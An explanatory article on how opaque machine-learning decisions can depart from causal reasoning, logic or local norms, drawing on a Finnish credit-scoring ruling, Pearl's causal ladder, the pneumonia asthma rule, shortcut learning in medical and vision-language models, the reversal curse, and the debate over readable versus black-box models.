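# Causality and Logic in Opaque AI Decisions: When Machine Reasoning Departs from Human Reasoning or Cultural Norms

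## What an opaque decision is, and what following cause or logic would mean

An AI system makes an opaque decision when the people who rely on the decision do not know how the system reached it. Most such systems are built with machine learning. Engineers run a training procedure on many past examples, which produces a model, a mathematical function that turns facts about a new case into a score, a label or a piece of text. Nobody wrote the model's steps by hand, and few people can follow them. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what to do when those steps rest on something other than real causes, break a rule of logic, or are sound but foreign to the way people in a given place reason.

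A loan refused in Finland in July 2015 raises most of the difficulties. A Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that its decision needed no justification, and then that it had relied on a statistical score from an outside service. He had no record of missed payments, and the lender did not consider his income. The score was based on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

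Someone in his position can make three different complaints. The first is that he cannot see the rule. Once he has seen it, he can object that it makes no sense, because he sees no reason why a rural address should make a man a worse debtor. Even if the rule is then shown to predict defaults rather well, he can object that people here do not judge one another this way. The Finnish authorities dealt with these complaints in separate proceedings. The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the company to tell a complainant the logic of its automated decision, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the scoring practice in April 2018 and imposed a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the order. Telling customers how many points a Finnish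 speaker loses would partly comply with the ombudsman's order but not with the tribunal's.

### Rules nobody can follow and rules that make no sense

A system can be opaque because a firm keeps its method secret, because its customers cannot read computer code, or because the method is too complicated for anyone to understand. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, use "opacity" more narrowly, for a process that people know exists but cannot see into. They point out that this has little to do with algorithms, since a bank manager can also keep his reasons to himself. They argue that two properties, which earlier writers had treated as one, set machine learning apart.

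A model is inscrutable when its rules are too many or too complex for a person to grasp. Selbst and Barocas test this by asking whether someone could take an applicant's details and work out the score in their head, or at least tell which way the score moves when one detail changes. This gets harder when an input's effect is uneven, reverses direction or jumps, and when there are many inputs, because people cannot picture a graph with more than three dimensions.

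A model is non-intuitive when people can state its rule but can find no sensible reason for it. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers using the fruit a customer eats at breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise. The rule is easy to apply, but there is no obvious reason to link fruit with shoes. The opposite case would be a credit model that combines four hundred facts about past repayments, with weights that depend on one another. A banker would consider every fact relevant but could not predict an applicant's score.

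Some rules are both hard to work through and hard to make sense of. In 1980, Winnie Taylor described a real American scorecard that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to a year and five months, and 27 points for a year and a half to three years and five months. Applicants did not get back to 39 points until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Other factors were scored the same way, so few customers could have worked out their total, and it is hard to see why someone who had just moved in would be a safer borrower than someone who had lived there for three years.

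A remedy for inscrutability can leave non-intuitiveness unresolved. In American credit law, under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on notices of refusal, a lender must name the factors that actually counted, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so an applicant may learn which factors led to her refusal without understanding why they mattered. Selbst and Barocas conclude that a non-intuitive rule requires an explanation of why its makers built it that way, which a description of the rule does not provide.

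### Causal models and Pearl's ladder

Selbst and Barocas rightly argue that causes can be as strange as correlations, in reply to critics who blame strange rules on "mere correlation" and want models to use only causes. Mood, sleep and food all affect what a person does, and a careful experiment can reveal a causal link as unexpected as anything in a database. They also write that the only advantage of causal models in such cases would be more reliable predictions, but causal models can also show what a change would do. A lender or legislature that wants fewer defaults needs to know this, and a correlation, however dependable, does not show it.

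A causal model is a set of variables with a statement of how each is produced by others. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally as background variables *U* that the model leaves unexplained, a probability for each of their values, and one function for every variable the model explains. For example, a causal model of a loan could have three variables: insecure work (*W*), a recent move (*M*) and default (*D*).

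*W* ← *U*<sub>W</sub>  
*M* ← *f*<sub>M</sub>(*W*, *U*<sub>M</sub>)  
*D* ← *f*<sub>D</sub>(*W*, *U*<sub>D</sub>)

People with insecure work move more often, and they default more often. *M* does not appear in the function for *D*, so moving house does nothing to anyone's ability to pay. Insecure work is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together though neither causes the other. Suppose 1,000 borrowers come out like this:

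| | Moved recently | Stayed put |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure work | 48 of 160 default | 12 of 40 default |
| Steady work | 8 of 160 default | 32 of 640 default |
| All borrowers | 56 of 320 (17.5%) | 44 of 680 (6.5%) |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three rungs of a ladder. On the rung of *association*, the lender asks how likely default is, given that this applicant moved recently. The bottom row gives the figure as 17.5 per cent, against 6.5 per cent.

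The rung of *intervention* covers questions such as how many borrowers would default if nobody moved. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the functions for the other variables unchanged. Pearl writes this one as *do*(*M* = 0). To find the result, we replace the function for *M* with the constant 0 and recalculate. *D* does not depend on *M*, so 100 of the 1,000 borrowers still default, the same number as if everybody had moved.

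The *counterfactual* rung concerns a single case, such as whether this man, who moved in spring and defaulted in autumn, would have paid if he had stayed. To answer this, one keeps his background factors as they were, changes only the move, and works through the functions again, finding in this example that he would still have defaulted.

Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one, because different causal models can produce the same evidence. Imagine a second world in which insecure work plays no part and the cost of moving makes people more likely to default. With suitable numbers, that world would produce the same bottom row, 56 of 320 and 44 of 680. But in that world, preventing everyone from moving would cut defaults from 100 to about 65. A lender whose files contain only addresses and defaults cannot tell which world it is in, and more files of the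 same kind will not help.

The error can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not, so the drug seems to help. But doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease show. Survival would be 25 per cent if doctors gave the drug to everyone and 40 per cent if they gave it to no one.

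Experiments avoid this problem, but they may not show what would have happened to a particular person under different treatment. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing to anybody, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, which would give identical trial results. Bareinboim and colleagues show that a patient who took the treatment and died would certainly have died without it in the first case, but would certainly have lived in the second. A lender that randomised its repayment terms could be left with the same doubt about whether a particular customer who failed to pay would have paid on different terms.

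They prove that this is the normal situation. If one drew a causal model at random, the probability that its lower-rung facts fixed all of its higher-rung facts would be zero. Causal inference is still possible, but only with assumptions added to the data. *Causal Inference* (2025), a survey of the field's three main frameworks, includes this requirement in its definition of the subject. In the loan example, suppose the lender records people's work and assumes that nothing else affects both moving and default. It can then compare movers and non-movers in the same kind of work. Among those in insecure work, 30 per cent default whether they moved or not, and among the rest 5 per cent do. The lender can now conclude that moving is harmless, but this conclusion depends on the assumption, which the data in the table cannot confirm.

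### What causes default and what causes refusal

The causes discussed so far have all been in the world, but an applicant who asks "why was I refused?" is asking about the lender's model. The model is a different causal system, so questions about what causes its decisions need separate answers.

Suppose the lender trains a model on addresses and defaults alone, and the model gives recent movers lower scores. A recent move then causes refusals, because changing that one entry on the form would remove the refusal, even though moving doesn't cause defaults. Insecure work causes many defaults but doesn't directly cause refusals, because the model has no entry for it. Someone who wants the loan needs to know how the model decides, while someone studying how people fall into debt needs to know what causes defaults in the world, and either would be misled by the other's answer.

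Counterfactuals are also easier to check in a model. Bareinboim and colleagues mention that the statistician Philip Dawid was sceptical about counterfactual statements in general, and nobody can bring back a dead patient and withhold the drug. But a lender can run its program again with "Swedish" in place of "Finnish", which is why it was possible to state flatly what would have happened to the Finnish applicant with a different mother tongue.

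Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that the two questions can have different answers in practice. They trained a simple model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and deliberately left out body mass index. Then they used two methods to compute feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to one output. The first method, which broke the correlations between inputs, gave body mass index no credit. The second, which preserved them, gave it some, although the model had never received it. On real loan records, the first method was more useful to a refused applicant, because changing the features it ranked highest lowered the model's estimate of risk much faster. On simulated data in which 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the second method found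 more of the 40. Even so, the second method does not separate causes from correlations. On the loan data, it would give credit to moving house, which predicts default but does not cause it.

Researchers often confuse these questions. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, the two most popular attribution methods, and found that 42 per cent treated explanations of a model as findings about the data. One paper used such an explanation to conclude what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. The error Ragodos and colleagues counted concerns how variables are associated in the data, which is a weaker claim than causation. A reader who takes such a finding as causal has therefore made two leaps, from the model to the data and from association to cause.

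The ladder also applies inside a model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a language model that declines a harmful request. A researcher may find that certain activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, predict when it declines. Something earlier in the network could be producing both the activations and the answer, as insecure work produced both moves and defaults. If replacing the activations changes the answer, that is better evidence, but it shows only that they matter under the conditions tested, not that they are *the* mechanism of refusal.

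### Validity

Following logic is a narrower matter than following causes. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Consider:

> Every borrower who moves house defaults.  
> Anna is a borrower who moved house.  
> Therefore Anna defaulted.

Anna repaid every cent. The conclusion is false and the argument is valid all the same, since the fault lies in the first premise. An argument can also fail with a true conclusion: "all defaulters have missed a payment, Bo has missed a payment, so Bo is a defaulter" is invalid even if Bo did default. (How well people and language models keep validity apart from believability is something experimenters have tested.)

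When people call a scoring decision illogical, they are usually objecting to its premises rather than its validity. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 40 points, and an applicant scores 37. Refusing him follows validly from those premises, and a working program will do it every time. He is more likely to dispute the 40-point threshold or how he came to have 37. It would be illogical to conclude that he will default because he is a man and men default more often than women. Those premises support only a higher probability that he will default. Svea Ekonomi agreed that its score might differ significantly from the profile of the individual applicant.

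### Habit, norm and custom

"The machine does not reason as we do" can therefore mean several things, and any one of them can be true of a decision without the others.

Machine reasoning may depart from human habit. No loan officer weighs four hundred repayment facts at once, but a model that does so may break no rule of inference and offend nobody. Machine reasoning may also depart from a norm of reasoning, such as validity or the rule against inferring causes from correlations. A program would make this second kind of mistake, which people also make, if it advised a lender to reduce defaults by discouraging customers from moving, just because customers who move default more often.

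Or it may depart from a local custom, which can happen even when the statistics are sound. AlgorithmWatch reports that men in Finland do default more often than women, so a score that uses gender has some statistical basis, and people also judge individuals by their group. The tribunal still ruled it out. FIN-FSA (2020), the Finnish financial regulator, summarised the decision for banks, saying that a lender may never use gender, that native language is "particularly reprehensible", and that age may be acceptable mainly where the applicant is young. American law permits age in certain credit scoring systems. A model that used the same rule about age in both countries could predict equally well in each but be acceptable in only one.

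There are four main views of what to ask of opaque systems. The first is that developers should build models whose rules people can read, at least for decisions that matter. The second is that models can stay complicated, but people should be told which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, so that a refused applicant learns what would have led to approval. The third is that researchers should trace the mechanism inside the network that produced the output. The fourth is that those who use a system owe the people it affects a justification for relying on it, which they can give without knowing the mechanism.

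## Why trained models can break causal and logical expectations

To train a model, engineers choose a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded answers, and a program adjusts the model until its loss on past examples is small. They then test it on examples held back from the same collection. Any pattern that helps predict the recorded answers lowers the loss, and a pattern that holds in the training examples will usually hold in the held-back ones too. Neither training nor testing checks whether the pattern is causal, so the lender's model that marked down recent movers would pass its test.

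### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried using machine learning to predict pneumonia patients' probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

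Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

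Such a rule can be both accurate and dangerous, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients come to a hospital and 100 of them have asthma. The hospital puts all the asthmatics in intensive care, where 5 per cent of them die. Without intensive care, 20 per cent would die. Among the other patients, 10 per cent die, whether they are at home or in hospital.

| | Patients | Deaths in the records | Deaths if sent home |
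|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| No asthma | 900 | 90 (10%) | 90 (10%) |

A model trained on these records would predict a risk of 5 per cent for asthmatics and 10 per cent for the rest. Its predictions would also be right for next year's patients if the hospital kept treating patients the same way. But if the hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would send the asthmatics home first, and 20 of them would die instead of 5. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because those records come from the same hospital, which gave every asthmatic intensive care.

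Unlike moving in the loan example, which had no effect on default, asthma did lower the death rate in the invented figures, because it led to intensive care that prevented deaths. Requiring models to use only causes would therefore not have excluded the rule. The records show how many asthmatics die under the present routine, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how many would die if it intervened by changing that routine.

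The project's logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and correct it. They were sure the networks had learned it too, and they knew ways to fix this one error, such as retraining a network without asthma as an input. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home, and nobody would have known to check for that error.

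The worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project, and it predicted lower risk for people with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients in those two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

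### Treatment that hides risk

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects in the pneumonia records from 1987 and 1988. After adjustment for the other recorded facts, the odds of death were 20 per cent lower for patients with asthma, 18 per cent lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30 per cent lower for those with a history of chest pain. The effects did not depend on the kind of model used, so a better algorithm would not have removed them.

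Lengerich and colleagues also showed how routine medical practice can produce such patterns. Doctors often begin a treatment when a test result passes a round-number threshold. If the risk without treatment rises smoothly with the test result, the recorded death rate climbs up to the threshold, then drops suddenly where treatment begins. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop becomes a hump. When the treatment is very effective, the sickest patients can die less often than moderately sick ones, which the researchers call a paradoxical risk.

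Both shapes appeared in three sets of intensive-care records, collected over several decades at one hospital. The risk of death rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range, which ends at 145 units, but fell from 150, the level at which doctors gave more fluids. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. Some patterns faded as care improved, including sudden rises in risk at the ages of 50, 55 and 60. But the pattern for creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, grew stronger. In the newest records, risk peaked at moderately raised levels and fell sharply at the highest levels, where patients were more likely to receive continuous dialysis. Improved treatment therefore made the records less reliable for judging the danger of untreated kidney failure.

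Lengerich and colleagues matched several of these dips to changes in patients' treatment, which makes their explanation plausible. They acknowledge that only studies that follow new patients could establish that the thresholds caused the differences.

### Shortcuts

The asthma rule at least reflected the care doctors had given patients. Other patterns come from how people assembled the data. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer system that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous.

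Testing a model on data from a different source can reveal a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* trained models to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models did well on new X-rays from the collection they had trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Real signs of the disease should look much the same everywhere, so the models had probably relied on features specific to their training collection. Models trained on a collection from a single region, where the researchers expected fewer shortcuts, also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

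Another way to test whether a model is using logic is to remove part of the input that the task depends on. In one standard test of inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small language model trained on both sentences got 89.4 per cent right. The same kind of model trained on the second sentence alone got 61.6 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The relationship between the sentences can't be judged from the second alone, so much of a model's score can come from wording that happens to go with particular answers.

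### Models that fit equally well

A shortcut is unavoidable in some data, because if the ink marks carry information that the photograph of the skin lacks, the model with the fewest errors has to use them. D'Amour and colleagues point out that in many other cases, a good model and a bad one fit the data equally well. Imagine a hospital where every X-ray of a sick patient has a shadow on the lung and a printed label in the corner, and no X-ray of a healthy patient has either. A model that looks for the shadow and a model that reads the label would both get every case right, and more X-rays from this hospital would not distinguish them. At a hospital that prints no labels, the model that looks for the shadow would still work, but the one that reads the label would classify every patient as healthy.

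D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on data held back from training. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. Which model the process returns can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as the model's starting values. The researchers trained models with different seeds, then ran stress tests using inputs chosen to probe one kind of behaviour. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with the same scores on held-back data behaved differently in the stress tests. If the data had made a shortcut unavoidable, all the models should have failed in the same way. The results also suggest that developers could require the right behaviour without losing accuracy on held-back data.

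Large commercial models can also get nearly equal scores while using their inputs differently. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave several of them medical questions with images from the journal *JAMA*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.84 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 84.75. Without the images, Gemini fell to 74.93 per cent but o3 only to 82.65. Because the models came from different companies, this is a looser comparison than one between models that differ only in their random seed. Still, a buyer who saw only the first pair of scores would have had no reason to think the two models used the images differently.

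### Whether large models still take shortcuts

Gu and colleagues also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66 per cent of them right with the image and 38 per cent without it, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without the image fell to 20 per cent, which suggests that it had been using clues from the combination of options.

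Later studies found the same thing on a larger scale. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the images and videos, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in detail, with no sign of doubt. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from that test, still without the X-rays, it beat the leading models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

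*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed clues from medical questions to find out which ones affected models' accuracy. A group of openly available models averaged 62.6 per cent on questions with images, 54.0 per cent without the images, and 29.7 per cent when given only the answer options. In 306 questions, the right option was longer or more specific than the others. Rewriting the options to remove this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Exam writers have long known that human candidates exploit the same clue.

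A model may still use an image when it has one. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 per cent to 52, so it often followed the new image, though much less reliably. The new images may also have been harder to read. Still, training may do little to make a model use images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proves that when images add little to what the question already reveals, a model that ignores them can have almost the lowest possible loss. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish that model from one that uses images. Across the paper's ten domains, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

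### Answers scored one at a time

Logical consistency is a relation between answers, but the basic training of a language model scores them separately. Most language models learn by predicting each word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, they predict tokens, which may be parts of words.) The loss adds up one penalty per word:

loss = −Σ log *p*(word | the words before it)

The training loss has no term that compares what the model writes in one place with what it writes in another. If a model states a fact correctly in one reply and denies an obvious consequence of it in the next, the loss penalizes the denial only if the training text contains that consequence. Training a model to predict human text can also reward human habits of reasoning, perhaps including content effects, in which people judge whether an argument is valid partly by how believable its conclusion is.

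Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. The researchers found signs of the same pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent's name.

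When the prompt contained "A is B", the models easily inferred "B is A". The formula suggests why they did not learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". That training raises the probability of B after A but does not directly affect the probability of A after B.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that a reversed sentence does not always follow from the original. For example, "Anna is a borrower" does not mean that every borrower is Anna. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that were each meant to fit only one person.

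*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reversal curse persisted even in models trained on trillions of words and word fragments, but that training on reversed text as well helped a great deal. Later work attributed the curse to word order. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models did understand inverse relations, and seeing facts in both orders during training largely removed the failures. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a fix that changes only the training data and works even in a very small network.

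These cures may not teach a model that the two sentences state one fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary next-word training still gave almost no correct reversals. Two other methods, which hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in, reached 86 and 45 per cent accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero. The models' activations for a fact and for its reverse were also far apart, as if the model had stored two separate entries. The researchers used fairly small models and could not rule out a more complicated link between the entries. If they are right, a developer who wants other pairs of answers to agree may have to train for each kind of agreement separately.

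### When a model must have learned causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, also give a mathematical argument that good enough performance requires causal knowledge. They studied agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal, and measured regret, which is how much worse an agent does on average than the best possible choice. They proved that if an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to its surroundings, its choices contain an approximate causal model of those surroundings. The approximation improves as regret falls, and it is exact for a perfect agent.

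The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. In the invented pneumonia figures, suppose an agent must label asthmatics "high risk" whenever their chance of death is above 10 per cent, and that the label does not affect their care. We tell the agent that a fraction *q* of them, chosen at random, will not get intensive care. Their average chance of death is then 20*q* + 5(1 − *q*) per cent, which passes 10 per cent when *q* is one third. Someone who knew the 10 per cent limit and the 5 per cent death rate in intensive care could see the label change at one third and calculate that asthmatics without intensive care die at a rate of 20 per cent. Richens and Everitt show that asking enough questions of this kind recovers the whole causal model, including causes that the agent never observes directly.

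The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable that affects the outcome, and with random mixtures of those interventions. It is told what has changed but cannot retrain. The best decision must also depend on the circumstances, because an agent that could always make the same choice would succeed without any knowledge. Even under these conditions, the theorem has exceptions, where the numbers happen to cancel out exactly.

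The result also requires that the decision not affect the outcome by changing the surroundings. Labelling a patient's risk can meet this condition, but sending her home does not, because it changes her treatment. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to decisions that change the surroundings. The later paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate outcome can be optimal without learning how its actions change its surroundings.

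The theorem does not show that any existing system is robust enough to qualify, or guarantee that training will produce one that is. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model. Richens and Everitt also stress that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data cannot identify. In the invented hospital, every asthmatic went to intensive care, so the records do not show that 20 per cent would have died at home. No network, however large, could have learned that figure from those records alone.

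## The case for models whose rules people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when a decision can deprive people of their liberty or their life, the model itself should be readable. A hospital or lender that cannot follow its model could instead keep it and add a tool that explains each decision, but Rudin thinks this is the wrong remedy when the stakes are that high.

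An explanation added to an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. It cannot match the original in every case, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree on 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten. Comparing the outputs reveals those errors, but not a worse kind, which can occur when the two models reach the same answer from different facts.

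Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal record. But ProPublica's model assumed that scores change linearly with age and criminal record, and COMPAS seems to use a more complicated formula. Rudin therefore thinks it possible that COMPAS never used race, and that including race only helped ProPublica's model fit the scores. The formula is a trade secret, so outsiders cannot read it to check whether it uses race.

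Rudin contrasts COMPAS with three rules that a machine-learning program found in records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They wrongly predicted an arrest, and wrongly predicted no arrest, about as often as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistyped 1 per cent of those entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one mistake. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Readable rules can still be unacceptable. The first rule counts a defendant's sex against him, which Finnish regulators would not allow a lender to do.

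### A score made of curves

Many medical problems need more than three rules. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and others use a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, of which the best-known version is the explainable boosting machine. For a patient's probability of dying, *p*, the formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>jk</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>, *x*<sub>k</sub>)

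Every patient starts with the same score, β<sub>0</sub>. Each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age, and each *f*<sub>j</sub> is a curve that gives the points for every value of that fact. Each *f*<sub>jk</sub> gives the points for a combination of two facts, and software can draw it as a coloured map. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−total</sup>) converts the total into a probability.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs, so an extra year of age adds the same number of points at 30 as at 80. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained, the age curve was flat up to 50, climbed quickly from 66 to 90, and then levelled off. The training program fitted the single curves first, then searched for pairs of facts that accounted for the remaining errors, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

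The following invented model has three terms and is scoring an 80-year-old with asthma:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | −2.2 |
| Age: 80 | +0.7 |
| Asthma: yes | −0.5 |
| Age and asthma together | −0.1 |
| Total | −2.1 |

The total corresponds to an 11 per cent chance of dying. The table is the model's whole calculation for this patient, so it is necessarily a faithful explanation of the prediction.

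Real models can be much longer. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each patient, they ranked the terms by how many points each contributed and found that often fewer than 100 mattered. By Selbst and Barocas's test, such a model is partly inscrutable. A doctor can look up whether changing one fact raises or lowers the score, but she could not work out the total in her head.

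### Finding and editing a bad term

A doctor who reads the invented model will notice that asthma lowers the score. If she finds that intensive care is the reason, as it was in the 1990s project, she can delete both terms that involve asthma. The patient's total then rises to −1.5 and the predicted risk to 18 per cent.

Deleting the terms only makes the model ignore asthma. In the previous section's invented hospital, asthma without intensive care doubled the risk of death from 10 to 20 per cent, so the asthma term would have to add about 0.8 points. The doctor can redraw the term, but she has to get the number from a source other than the hospital's records.

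Curves can also expose faults in the data. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient in the pneumonia records had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because whoever compiled the records had entered normal rates as zero. But this method depends on someone finding the curve surprising, so a false pattern that matches what doctors expect could go unnoticed.

Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model may not fully remove the pattern, because the new model could recover part of it from related facts, such as wheezing. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to leave the troublesome fact in during training, let the model become as biased as it can, and then edit the result.

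This advice helps, but a recent test shows its limits. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used 442,067 people's answers to an American health survey to predict who had ever had a heart attack (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*). At the chosen threshold, the share of heart attacks their explainable boosting machine detected was on average 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points. The researchers attribute the rest to other facts that vary with sex.

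The researchers got the gap down to 1.0 point only by also adjusting the starting scores of men and women separately, which put sex back into the decision. A Finnish lender could not make that adjustment. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for XGBoost, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, so closing the gap did not require a readable model. But with the readable model, the researchers could publish each edit for others to inspect or reverse.

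### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a meaningful fact. Two comparisons from Caruana and colleagues and one from Bin Tareaf and colleagues support her. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth, on loan records from the American credit-scoring company FICO. The figures are AUCs, the measure used earlier for the pneumonia models.

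| What the models predicted | Best readable model | Best inscrutable model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Default on a loan | 0.806 | 0.799 |
| Past heart attack | 0.843 | 0.844 |

The loan records came from a competition in which FICO asked entrants to build an inscrutable model and then explain it. According to Rudin, the organisers had not expected that a readable model could do as well. In the heart-attack study, the choice of facts mattered far more than the choice of model. All ten models scored about 0.05 lower without two facts that doctors usually record only after they suspect heart disease: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan.

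A wider comparison is less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053, that represent real prediction tasks. It rates methods as chess players are rated, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of doing better on a given dataset. In the late-2026 rankings reproduced in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the explainable boosting machine has 1,254 points. CatBoost, another method that combines decision trees, has 1,400, and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained on many tables that can make predictions from a new one without further training. These ratings imply that CatBoost would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 70 per cent of datasets, and that Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98 per cent.

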